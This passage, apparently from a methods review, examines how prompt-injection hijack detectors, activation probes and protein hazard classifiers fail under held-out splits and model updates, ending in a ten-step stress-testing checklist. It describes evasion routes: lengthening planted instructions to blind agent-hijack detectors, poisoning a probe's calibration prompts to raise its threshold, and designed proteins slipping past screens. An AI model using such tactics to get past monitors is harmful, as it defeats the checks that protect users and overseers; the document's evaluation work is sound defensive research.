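The remedy is to include unknown tools in training. For the sequence model, Abbasi and colleagues randomly replaced 20% of the tool tokens in training with the unknown token, a form of dropout. For the regression, they added a second copy of the training data with every tool count set to zero. The sequence model did no worse on the ordinary test and much better when tools were hidden, although its AUROC of 0.794 was still below the 0.830 achieved using behaviour alone. The regression trained with the added copy ranked sessions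 in held-out domains almost exactly as the behaviour detector did.

Dropout doesn't solve every problem with thresholds, because sessions from a new domain can receive higher or lower scores overall even when the detector can process everything in them. The team also built a detector that uses an existing language model to convert each step's text into a numerical representation, so it can process a new tool name like any other text. Its AUROC was at least 0.904 in every held-out domain. But at the training threshold, its recall fell from 79.6% on the ordinary test to 34.5% in banking and 62.0% in e-mail, and its FPR rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in the other three domains.

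Without tool names, the behavioural detectors depend mostly on the length of the observations, which an attacker can partly control. Adding 1,200 characters to each planted instruction cut recall from 77.1% to 3.3% for the behaviour-and-tools detector and from 68.2% to zero for the sequence model. The team did not check whether the longer instructions would still hijack an agent.

### When holding out tasks matters

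New tools lowered the scores on AgentDrift, but new tasks barely did. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, found the opposite for a detector that Abbasi and colleagues call MCPShield. It reads the calls that agents make through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Zavrak compared a random split with a split that kept all sessions of a task on the same side:

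| Features | AUROC, random split | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata: tool name, a code for the arguments, response length | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content: numerical representations of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The metadata detector loses 25.8 points, which Zavrak attributes to memorisation. Tasks in the RAS-Eval dataset use different subsets of its 34 tools, so a detector can learn what is typical of each task. The argument code may make this especially easy, since harmless runs of the same task are likely to pass the same arguments, and an attack that changes an argument changes the code. A detector that had memorised the normal codes for a task could detect the change without having learned anything about attacks, but those memorised codes would be useless for a new task.

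The size of the loss is uncertain because RAS-Eval has only 80 tasks, which leaves about 16 for the test, and Zavrak repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The metadata score of 0.640 has a standard deviation of 0.106 (10.6 points) between seeds, but the fall of 25.8 points is more than twice that.

On AgentDrift, Abbasi and colleagues tested a regression that uses only tool counts. Its AUROC was 0.777 on the ordinary split and 0.788 on unseen tasks. The way Pinjari and Saint-Germain built the dataset explains much of the difference:

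| | RAS-Eval | AgentDrift |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 80 | 250 |
| Tools | 34, with different subsets for different tasks | 103, in one fixed pool for each domain |
| Tool coverage with unseen tasks | Not reported | 1.0 |
| Tasks and labels | Different agents produced most harmless sessions and the attacks | 248 of 250 tasks occur in all four categories |

All the tasks in an AgentDrift domain draw on the same 20 to 23 tools. Holding out a task therefore removes no tools from training, and knowing the task barely helps predict the label. The features also differ, because tool counts don't encode the arguments. A harder split lowers the score only if it removes something the classifier was using.

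Pinjari and Saint-Germain expected another kind of leak, from the fictional user, company and contacts that make up each session's setting. Because of how the generation jobs ran, most settings in four of the five domains appear in only one category. Almost every test session also shares its setting with a training session. Yet when Abbasi and colleagues kept the training and test settings separate, they found no statistically clear drop in detector performance in any of 25 comparisons. The settings did leak information about the category, but the detectors either could not use it or had easier clues.

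Content features did better than metadata on unseen tasks in RAS-Eval, but they may contain a shortcut of their own. The harmless sessions come from eight language models, while all the attacks ran on one of them, glm-4-flash, so a detector that reads the text could learn that model's style. Zavrak found that metadata could not reveal which harmless sessions came from glm-4-flash, but the text still might. A test using only glm-4-flash sessions would remove the difference between models, but the dataset has too few harmless sessions from that model.

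### Moving from one benchmark to another

Abbasi and colleagues next trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, where only 7.5% of the tool calls use a familiar tool. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo itself and tested them on unseen tasks:

| Detector | AUROC after training on AgentDrift | AUROC after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
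| Behaviour and tools | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step representations | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word counts | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930, without training | – |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934, without training | – |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance. The last column shows that AgentDojo's hijacks are detectable, at least for a detector trained on similar data. The losses of 26 to 48 points are much larger than the 8 to 16.5 points that Fomin found for prompt classifiers by holding out one dataset at a time, but more conditions changed at once in this test.

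The word-count detector is nearly perfect on each benchmark but useless when transferred from one to the other. On AgentDrift, it can recognise the generator's templates. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary training sessions, 5% of hijacked ones and no hard negatives. On AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of the compromised runs and none of the harmless ones. A rule that looks for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. But the phrases also appear in 94.7% of the runs in which the attack failed, so the rule detects attempts but doesn't show whether the agent obeyed.

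AlignmentCheck doesn't process the observations, so it isn't exposed to the templates or planted phrases in them. It checks whether the agent's actions serve the user's request, which may be why it works on both benchmarks. The study can't establish this explanation because AlignmentCheck also differs from the trained detectors in other ways.

AlignmentCheck is good at ranking hijacked runs above harmless ones, but its alarms are unreliable. With Llama on AgentDojo, its standard rule catches 90.0% of hijacks but also flags 17.3% of harmless runs. If 2% of runs are hijacked, only 9.6% of its alarms are correct (its precision). With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flags only 3.8% of harmless runs and its precision is 32% (uncertainty range 20% to 59%). The same monitor with Sonnet has a precision of 5.4% on AgentDrift, so a company could not have predicted its precision on one benchmark from the other.

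Several features of the experiment make the transfer results hard to interpret:

- The two benchmarks have different tools, tasks, ways of writing attacks and definitions of a successful hijack. The experiment changes all of these together and can't show which one causes the failure.
- One model, GPT-4o, produced 81.3% of the compromised runs. Reweighting the runs to match the mix of models in the harmless ones left the behaviour-and-tools detector near chance, at 0.486, so this imbalance doesn't explain its failure.
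- In 101 compromised runs, the attacker only wanted to stop the agent from finishing. AgentDojo counts those attacks as successful whenever the task fails, whatever the reason.
- Meta, which released AlignmentCheck, had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo, so the prompt may suit that benchmark unusually well. Llama 3.3 70B may also find AgentDrift easier because the same model wrote its sessions.

The team tested only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction. Adding the failed attacks to the harmless test runs raised the trained detectors' AUROC to between 0.57 and 0.65, so the finding that they performed no better than chance depends partly on which runs count as negatives.

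### Updating the model behind a probe

A classifier can also start raising false alarms without any change in its traffic. Activation probes use the internal numbers of a language model, which change when the developer updates the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested the effect of keeping the old probe and threshold after an update. Their probes screened prompts, not responses.

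They trained each probe on the activations of one model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied both to an updated model of the same size. They made 18 comparisons covering 16 updates. The FPR at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058. Four of the comparisons show the range:

| Update | New FPR as a multiple of the old | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
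|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, one stage of chat training to the next | 1.05 | 82.9%, 83.7% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first comparison, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The reported multiple of 17.4 is slightly larger than the ratio of these two averages because it is the average of the ratios from 1,000 random divisions of the prompts. In the last comparison, the probe lost half of its recall, but AUROC did not show this loss.

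AUROC can stay the same when a model update changes how many prompts are flagged, because it depends only on the order of the scores. For example, suppose harmless prompts have an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 75% of the harmful ones. If an update adds 1 to every score, the same threshold flags 9.2% of the harmless prompts and 95% of the harmful ones. AUROC is 0.983 both before and after the update.

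Real updates often change the spread of the scores as well. Shire and Kim modelled this by giving the old harmless scores $x$ their new average $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$ in place of the old $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$:

$$\tilde x=\mu_1+(x-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}.$$

In the second phase of the study, the model predicted the change in the false positive rate (FPR) to within a factor of 1.5 for 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer. Many of these were easy to predict because the FPR barely changed. Among the 22 where it changed substantially, the model achieved this accuracy in 17. Adjusting only the average did so in 9, so the spread matters too.

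The same idea gives a check that needs no new labels. The developer keeps the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold $T$, runs them through the updated model and computes

$$G=\frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $G$ estimates the new FPR as a multiple of the old one, and the check raises a warning if it is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Shire and Kim compared it with other checks on 156 combinations of update and layer. A combination counted as damaged if the actual FPR had at least doubled or had fallen to half or less:

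| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, or is below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated FPR ratio, $G$ | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Statistical test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The simple count does about as well as the formula. Both figures for $G$ come from a set in which about two-thirds of the combinations were damaged. If an update caused damage only one time in ten, the precision formula implies that half of the warnings from $G$ would be false. The 156 combinations also come from only nine comparisons, so they are far from independent.

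When a model update changes the false positive rate (FPR), the developer can use the same stored prompts to choose a new threshold. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, the FPR returned to within 2% of its target, but recall did not always recover. For the Mistral base model on one dataset, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the threshold was reset.

The stored prompts also have to be protected from tampering. With 1,000 of them and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. An attacker who adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores can push the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe then catches less than 2% of misuse.

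It is unclear how often ordinary updates cause this much damage. Eight of the ten large increases came from the first phase, which mostly compared base models with their chat versions. Going from one to the other is a bigger change than most companies would make to a model already in use. The second phase covered new releases of chat models and stages of their training. Three of its nine comparisons crossed the limits, and in two of those the input format had also changed. All the models were open and had at most nine billion parameters.

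The content of an update seems to matter more than its size. In a separate experiment on one Mistral model, 25 steps of fine-tuning on general instructions raised the false positive rate to at most 1.6 times its target in any layer. The same number of steps on a safety dataset raised it to as much as 21 times the target. The results come from one training run each, but they suggest that developers should recheck the probe even after an update meant to make the model safer.

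### From a probe's score to an alarm

Setting a threshold also requires a decision about what counts as one false alarm. An agent may produce dozens of scores during a task, and a person has to deal with the alarm if any one of them crosses the threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how far apart the two rates can be. If each score has a probability $p$ of causing a false alarm and a harmless task has $n$ independent scores, the probability of at least one false alarm is

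$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If each score on a harmless task has a $p=5\%$ chance of raising a false alarm and the scores are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per task is 22.6% with five scores, 40.1% with ten and 64.2% with twenty. Scores from the same task are usually related, which makes the real rate lower, but not below 5%. A developer who wants to limit false alarms per task has to set the threshold using the highest score from each harmless task.

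That leaves fewer independent examples than the number of scores suggests. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ harmless tasks. If the true false-alarm rate at some level is $\alpha$, the chance that all $m$ tasks happen to score below that level is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To have 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than $\alpha$, the developer needs

$$m\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)} .$$

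That means 29 harmless tasks for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, the rate Anthropic used in its comparisons. These are the minimums for setting any threshold, and a threshold set with them may not catch much misuse.

Gao audited monitors for four prediction tasks, using thresholds with this kind of guarantee. The monitors combine activations with visible text, and all of them make their prediction before the model responds or acts. Only the AgentDojo task is about misuse:

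| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall with a 5% limit | Recall with a 10% limit | Actual FPR with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction (AgentDojo) | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | – |

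On the first two tasks in the table, the audit found that the thresholds kept false alarms within the limit, but the monitors missed about a quarter or more of the positive cases. Activations still helped on these tasks. With a 5% limit on false alarms, adding them to a text-only monitor raised recall on high-stakes requests from 37.8% to 64.2%.

On AgentDojo, a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced them in 20% of cases. An activation-only probe had a similar rate, 18.7%. Gao calculates that a rate that high would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so the test cases probably differed from the cases used to set the threshold.

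Another AgentDojo probe, which averages activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases with a 5% limit. The AUROC compares single attempts, while each case consists of ten attempts by the agent at the same task. A product that makes only one attempt would have different rates, and Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases. The result is therefore more a warning about AUROC than an estimate of how such probes perform.

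Only 23 independent harmless examples were available to set the monitor's threshold for the web agent, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting its false-positive rate as 0% would be accurate but misleading, because it flagged no misuse either.

Choosing between monitors by AUROC can also favour the wrong one. In an exploratory experiment on refusals, Gao trained a probe to rank well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC was lower than the original probe's (0.918 compared with 0.934), but with a 10% limit on false positives, it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, and its actual false-positive rate was 6.7% instead of 8.7%. A version trained for a 5% limit caught 57.4% of refusals, compared with 71.9% for the original, so the method needs testing at the limit the developer intends to use.

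## Does protein screening hold up when related sequences are held out?

A classifier that screens proteins instead of text can also have a high AUROC but poor recall. Some AI models design proteins and output them as sequences of letters, each standing for one of the 20 common amino acids that make up proteins. A hazard classifier estimates from this sequence whether the protein would be harmful. Companies that make DNA to order already use a simpler screen, checking each order for similarity to known hazards, as Hasan (2026) describes in *CRC-Screen*.

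Researchers mostly train and test hazard classifiers on natural proteins from public databases. Many of these proteins share an ancestor and still resemble each other. A random split therefore puts close relatives in both the training and test sets, much as it would have divided responses to the same prompt between them in Mishra and colleagues' data. The classifier can then label a test protein correctly just by recognising its family. For this reason, Teufel, Gíslason and colleagues consider random splits severely flawed for biological sequences (*GraphPart*, 2023).

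### Splitting by sequence identity

To compare two proteins, biologists align their sequences, inserting gaps where necessary so that similar stretches line up. Sequence identity is the share of positions that match:

$$\mathrm{id}(a,b)=\frac{\text{aligned positions with the same amino acid}}{\text{length of the comparison}} .$$

Two proteins that match at 40 of 100 positions are 40% identical. Researchers can divide the number of matches by the length of the aligned stretch, the whole alignment or the shorter protein, and the choice can change the percentage. An identity of 80% is strong evidence that two proteins are related if it comes from 40 matches in a stretch of 50, but very weak evidence if it comes from four matches in a stretch of five.

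For a clustered split with a 40% identity limit, a program groups similar proteins and the tester assigns whole groups to training or test. Ideally, every test protein $i$ then satisfies

$$\max_{j\in\text{training}}\mathrm{id}(i,j)\le 0.40 .$$

Common clustering programs do not guarantee that every test protein falls below the similarity limit with every training protein. Teufel and colleagues point out that CD-HIT and MMseqs2 check the limit only against one representative of each cluster. Suppose the limit is 40% identity and protein A is a representative. Protein B is 45% identical to A, so it joins A's cluster. Protein C is only 35% identical to A, so it starts a new cluster, even if it is 60% identical to B. The tester could then train on B and test on C.

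GraphPart compares all pairs of proteins and moves or removes proteins until no pair above the identity limit is split between training and test. A tester can also calculate each test protein's highest identity to any training protein, as *QMAP* (2026) does for antimicrobial peptides (short proteins that act against microbes). The two hazard benchmarks below use CD-HIT and MMseqs2 rather than GraphPart, so some of their test proteins may be more than 40% identical to a training protein.

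### SafeBench-Seq

*SafeBench-Seq* (Khan, 2025) combined 427 toxins from an earlier benchmark with 427 proteins from the public database UniProt that lack its "toxin" keyword. Khan excluded viral proteins and chose harmless proteins with about the same range of lengths as the toxins. Clustering produced 597 groups. The training set contained 477 of them (708 proteins), and the test set contained the other 120 (146 proteins). For comparison, a random split put 683 proteins in training and 171 in the test.

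The classifiers use 28 numbers for each protein: the share of each of the 20 amino acids, known as its composition, and eight general properties such as length and electric charge. Khan trained three standard kinds of classifier on them:

| Classifier | AUROC, random split | AUROC, clustered split | Recall at 1% FPR, random split | Recall at 1% FPR, clustered split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.901 | 0.871 | 19.8% | 9.5% |
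| Linear support vector machine | 0.898 | 0.865 | 15.1% | 8.3% |
| Random forest | 0.953 | 0.919 | 26.7% | 12.1% |

When related sequences are held out, AUROC falls by 3.0 to 3.4 points, less than the 4 to 8 points given in the paper's text. Recall at a 1% false positive rate falls by about half.

These differences are uncertain. The random forest's 95% intervals for the two splits overlap, both for AUROC (0.917–0.979 with the random split and 0.866–0.961 with the clustered one) and for recall (20.0–84.4% and 6.7–29.6%). Each kind of split was also tried only once, on different test proteins, so one test set may have been easier. All three classifiers did worse on the clustered split, but that adds little evidence because they were tested on the same proteins within each split.

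Recall is especially hard to measure with so few harmless proteins. If about half of the 146 test proteins are harmless, one false alarm already gives an FPR of 1.4%, so the result depends on whichever harmless protein gets the highest score. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because Khan calculated them by resampling individual proteins, as if relatives were independent examples. The paper's title nevertheless describes the intervals as cluster-aware.

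Khan also tested for shortcuts with classifiers that used only length or only composition, and their AUROCs were about 0.50 to 0.55. This is expected for length, since the two classes were matched, but puzzling for composition. Nearly all of the 28 features can be calculated from composition and length, yet the classifiers that use those features reach 0.87 to 0.92 on the clustered split.

In a third test, Khan shuffled the amino acids within each test protein. Khan reports that performance fell, without giving figures, and concludes that the classifiers use the order of the amino acids. But shuffling preserves a protein's length and composition, so it leaves most of the features unchanged. The main exception is an instability index, which depends on neighbouring pairs of amino acids. These tests therefore don't rule out the possibility that the classifiers rely on composition as a shortcut.

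### BioFirewall and its shortcut baselines

*BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a system that screens AI agents' plans for editing genomes. The paper also tests a separate protein classifier that the released system does not use. In this classifier, ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, converts each protein into 1,280 numbers. A logistic regression then classifies the protein from those numbers, much as an activation probe classifies text from a language model's activations.

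The team trained the classifier on 1,556 proteins and tested it on 844 others, 482 of them toxins and 362 harmless. The test proteins form 444 clusters at the 40% limit, and none of these clusters contributed to training. The team compared the classifier with three much simpler baselines:

| What the score is based on | AUROC | Recall at about 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 representation | 0.988 | 72.0% |
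| Composition alone | 0.930 | 56.2% |
| Length alone | 0.862 | 13.1% |
| Highest identity to any training toxin | 0.823 | 20.7% |

The classifier does far better than the similarity search, but the search was bound to do poorly because the split removed the test toxins' close relatives from the training data. Ranking the test proteins by length alone, without using the sequences themselves, works better than ranking them by similarity.

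Even when clusters are held out, a classifier can rely on superficial features that unrelated toxins share. Two toxins with less than 40% sequence identity can both be short and have similar amino acid compositions. If the harmless proteins are usually longer or have a different composition, the classifier can use that difference on clusters it has never seen. The high AUROC therefore shows that the classifier can separate these toxins from these harmless proteins, but not that it recognises what makes a protein hazardous.

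The classifier's advantage over composition is also uncertain at a low FPR. The 95% interval for its recall is 43.4% to 89.1%, which easily includes composition's recall of 56.2%. The interval is wide partly because only four harmless proteins score above the threshold, giving an actual FPR of 1.105%. Unlike Khan, the team resampled whole clusters, which accounts for the similarity between related proteins. Even with a recall of 72%, only about 6% of alarms would be correct if one protein in 1,000 were hazardous.

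To test whether composition explains the result, Mahaboob Ali and colleagues trained another version against a second network whose task was to recover composition from that version's internal representation, much as Fomin did with the source dataset. This version reached an AUROC of 0.985, 5.4 points above composition alone (interval 2.5 to 9.9). Its recall at the low FPR was 53.9% (interval 2% to 91%), slightly below that of composition alone.

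So the ranking probably uses more than composition. The paper calls the remaining signal function-driven, but it could also come from length or from differences between the organisms that supplied the toxins and the harmless proteins. The new version did not clearly beat composition at the low FPR, a requirement the team had set in advance, and they claim no advantage there.

The team also gave the 844 sequences to three Claude models as LLM judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered every time and let all 482 toxins through. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless proteins, so its score depends on how refusals are counted. Leaving them out gives a recall of 28% and an FPR of 1.5%, while counting them as alarms gives 83% and 8.0%. At the same 8.0% FPR, the ESM-2 classifier catches 98.8% of the toxins. But that classifier could learn from 1,556 labelled examples how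 toxins and harmless proteins differ in this dataset, including any shortcuts, so its lead over the judges doesn't show that it is better at recognising protein function.

### Holding out groups of species

Hasan used a dataset of 200 toxins and 400 other proteins, and held out the toxins from one group of species at a time, for ten groups. Hasan set each threshold on 51 to 58 toxins reserved for that purpose, using a rule that aims to keep the miss rate below 5%. With so few toxins, the rule allows at most one miss. At these thresholds, a screen based on similarity alone flagged every harmless protein in all ten rounds.

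Hasan attributes this to the missing group, but the toxins that set the threshold come from the other groups, and the harmless test proteins are a random sample. A more likely cause is that some of the toxins used to set the threshold resemble none of the reference toxins, which forces the threshold down to the lowest scores. This could also have happened with an ordinary random split.

Adding two more signals (a panel of five LLM judges and a comparison of text representations) removed nearly all of the false alarms. The combined screen missed no toxins and flagged one harmless protein across the ten rounds. But the added signals are based on each protein's database entry, including its name, keywords and a description of its function, not its sequence. The toxin labels come from one of those keywords, so unless Hasan removed it first, the input contained the label, whichever group was held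 out. Even without the keyword, the description of a known toxin could reveal the label. A newly designed protein would also have no such expert-written entry.

### What matched negatives would add

A clustered split limits how closely the test toxins resemble the training toxins, but it doesn't control how the toxins differ from the harmless proteins. In the BioFirewall test, only 3 of the 444 clusters contain both toxins and harmless proteins, with just one harmless protein in each, so the classifier almost never had to distinguish a toxin from a harmless relative.

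The choice of negatives is a known problem in peptide research. Sidorczuk, Gagat and colleagues (2022) identify it as a source of bias in *Benchmarks in antimicrobial peptide prediction are biased*. According to the review *Bioactive peptides targeting dyslipidemia and atherosclerosis* (2026), negatives drawn from UniProt can differ from the positives in length and composition, and biased negatives inflate accuracy. *AutoPeptideML* (2024) instead draws negatives from other biologically active peptides, so that their physical and chemical properties resemble those of the positives. Khan's results for toxins also depend on the negatives, because harmless proteins from bacteria were generally easier to classify than those from organisms such as animals and plants.

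Protein screening could use two kinds of matched negatives. Harmless proteins with the same length and composition as the toxins would make those two shortcuts useless. Harmless relatives of the toxins would test whether the classifier can distinguish proteins that have a similar sequence and structure but different effects. Here is how the AUROC of three imaginary classifiers might change, always on held-out clusters:

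| Harmless proteins in the test | Classifier that uses composition | Classifier that uses general structure | Classifier that recognises hazardous function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Matched for length and composition | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Harmless relatives of the toxins | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

With a random sample, all three look good, and the last two are indistinguishable. Only the harmless relatives separate them clearly.

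Finding such proteins is difficult because a missing toxin keyword doesn't prove that a protein is harmless. Perhaps nobody has studied it, and this risk is greater for relatives of known toxins. The labels would need direct evidence of harmlessness. A protein's composition also affects what it does, so matching proteins on composition can remove evidence that a classifier could legitimately use, just as deleting dangerous words from a prompt can.

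### Natural proteins as a stand-in for designed ones

Khan uses held-out clusters to approximate unseen threats. But both SafeBench-Seq and the BioFirewall test contain natural proteins, whose differences arose through evolution. Proteins designed by AI may differ from known toxins in other ways. Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, argue that because artificial proteins may not resemble known ones, they may be especially hard for models trained on natural proteins.

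The clustered tests could be harder or easier than tests on designed proteins. A redesigned version of a known toxin might keep its length and overall structure, which could make it easier to recognise than a natural toxin from an unfamiliar family. A design with no natural counterpart could be harder to recognise, particularly if someone had selected it because it passed the screen.

There is evidence that designed proteins can evade similarity-based screening. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI-generated variants of proteins of concern evaded existing tools. Updates to those tools then improved detection. The study doesn't show how well the classifiers discussed here would detect designed proteins. The BioFirewall team also acknowledges that its toxins are safe substitutes for the agents of greatest concern, so its results may not carry over even to natural versions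 of those agents.

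## How should a misuse classifier be stress-tested?

The same ten steps can be used to test classifiers of prompts, responses, agent sessions and proteins. The order matters because a mistake in one step affects the later ones. For example, if copies of the test data remain in the training data, the later scores mean little. Most of the mistakes are familiar from other areas of computer security. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a catalogue of ten, including inaccurate labels, unsuitable baselines, neglect of base rates and tests done only in the laboratory.

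### 1. State the use and the tolerable false-positive rate

The developer writes down what text the classifier will read, what counts as misuse, what happens after an alarm and how many false alarms are tolerable. If a company screens 100,000 responses a day and its reviewers have time for 200 false alarms, it can tolerate a false-positive rate (FPR) of about 0.2%.

A test set's labels can fail to match the classifier's intended use. This mismatch explains Baszta's many false alarms on BAN-PL, where the labels record moderators' decisions. Górski and colleagues tested another Polish guard, Sójka, on the same posts, and it flagged only 23.0% of the harmless ones and had a higher F1. The benchmark is therefore usable, and Baszta had learned a different task. A developer who finds such a mismatch needs either another benchmark or new training labels.

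### 2. Audit the overlap

The developer searches the training and validation data for every test text, including partial matches and translations. The search has to cover all the text in each record. Before fine-tuning a language model on one public set of conversations, Shire and Kim removed 7,598 examples whose main prompt also appeared in the data for their probes. They later found 763 of their own prompts in the remaining conversations, in turns the first search had not covered.

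If any test examples match training examples, the developer should delete them from the training data and retrain, since deleting them from the test leaves the classifier unchanged. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that developers also often mix training and test data by accident during preprocessing. This could happen if a developer standardises features using averages over the whole dataset.

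### 3. Group related examples

The developer records the request each example answers, the template it follows, the model that wrote it and the dataset it came from. Examples that share one of these attributes form a group, and the developer puts the whole group into either training or test. The same response can belong to several groups, so it is usually easier to make one split by request and another by model than to find a single split that keeps both kinds of group whole.

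Holding out a group that contains only one label measures either recall or false alarms, but not both. Eleven of the 17 datasets in Fomin's study of prompt classifiers have this problem. The best remedy is to collect examples with the missing label from the same source.

### 4. Run random and harder splits side by side

Both splits should use the same training method, the same amount of data and similar proportions of harmful examples. A classifier that fails this test usually scores high on the random split and much lower on the harder one, as Fomin found when holding out datasets. The developer can then move half of the group it failed on into the training data and test on the other half. If the score recovers, the classifier needs more varied training data; otherwise, the labels may be poor or the input may lack the necessary information.

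Harder splits also help developers choose between versions of a classifier. Górski and colleagues tried two common changes to training that raised F1 on familiar data but lowered it on the Gadzi Język benchmark. On four other benchmarks, the differences between versions were within the noise, so developers should not base the choice on a single harder split. The final test must use data from sources that the developer did not use to choose a version.

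### 5. Measure learning curves

The developer varies the number of training examples and the number of sources separately, then collects more of whichever raises the score on held-out sources. If neither helps and the score is still too low, the problem may lie in the labels, the input or the type of classifier. A near-perfect score after ten or twenty examples may mean that the classifier relies on a shortcut.

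### 6. Run single-feature baselines and removals

The developer looks for shortcuts by training simple classifiers on one suspicious feature at a time, such as length or formatting, and by retraining the real classifier without that feature. If a simple classifier performs nearly as well as the real one, the real one may be relying on a shortcut. When Abbasi and colleagues tested their behaviour detector on new domains, a version using only two measures of observation length, which an attacker can partly control, came within 5.3 AUROC points of the version using all ten features. Removing those two measures lowered the detector's score by 11 to 22 points.

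The developer can add examples in which the feature doesn't predict the label, such as hijacked sessions with long observations and harmless sessions with short ones. Deleting the feature is riskier because, as *Dos and Don'ts* points out, a correlation that is spurious in one setting may be a valid signal in another.

### 7. Fix the threshold without test data

The developer sets the threshold on validation data, using the FPR limit from the first step, and then keeps it fixed. The validation data must include ordinary harmless text. Górski and colleagues first fitted Baszta's thresholds to part of Gadzi Język, which contains almost no harmless text, and the classifier then flagged every safe text. Thresholds fitted to more balanced data reduced the FPR to 5.5%, but average F1 across the five categories on Gadzi Język fell from 0.700 to 0.496.

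If the false positive rate in the test exceeds the limit, the developer has to choose a new threshold on validation data closer to real use, then test it on unused examples. Competing classifiers need their thresholds tuned and tested in the same way. With tuned thresholds, Baszta had an average F1 of 0.699, compared with 0.619 for Sójka at its default threshold. With both tuned on the same data, Sójka scored 0.782 and Baszta 0.712, a difference that could be due to chance.

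### 8. Compute precision at realistic prevalence

Companies rarely know how common misuse is, so the developer should calculate precision for several plausible rates of misuse. It helps to do this separately for ordinary harmless text and for harmless text that looks suspicious, since their false positive rates can be very different.

The test set doesn't need to contain misuse at a realistic rate. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues discarded hijacked sessions until hijacks made up only 2% of the test set. For one detector, this made the uncertainty range 2.46 times as wide as keeping every session and reweighting the results to that rate.

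If the calculation predicts more false alarms than reviewers can handle, the developer can raise the threshold and accept more misses, or send flagged items to a second classifier. The developer can also make the consequence of an alarm milder, for example by logging the response instead of blocking it.

### 9. Test on fresh private data

The developer now collects new harmful and harmless examples that resemble real use. People label them without seeing the classifier's verdicts, and the developer scores the classifier on them once. If the score is lower than on the harder splits, the new examples may be more difficult, or they may differ from the training data in a way that no split covered. Reading the misclassified examples can help the developer tell which. The developer can add half of the new examples to the training data and keep the rest for the next test.

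A private test becomes less reliable each time a team uses it to compare versions. Górski and colleagues compared five configurations of Baszta against Sójka on Gadzi Język. The main version's small lead over Sójka in F1 pooled over categories had a p-value of 0.011. Correcting for five comparisons raises the p-value to 0.055, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

### 10. Repeat after each model update

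After updating a model, the developer can retest an activation probe by running stored prompts through the updated model to get new scores. To retest a guard that reads text, the developer has to collect new responses from the updated model, because the guard will give stored responses the same scores as before.

For prompt probes, Shire and Kim recommend remeasuring the false positive rate (FPR) at the threshold in use. How much the FPR changes depends on the target rate. It at least doubled or halved in eleven comparisons when the threshold was set for a 1% FPR, but in five of those it changed by less than a factor of two when the threshold was set for 5%.

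The stored prompts should include harmless ones that contain alarming words. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false positive rate in the main test was only 1.2 times as high, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of the safe prompts in XSTest. The developer also needs stored harmful prompts to check recall after resetting the threshold. If recall is too low, the probe needs retraining.

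### How many test examples are enough?

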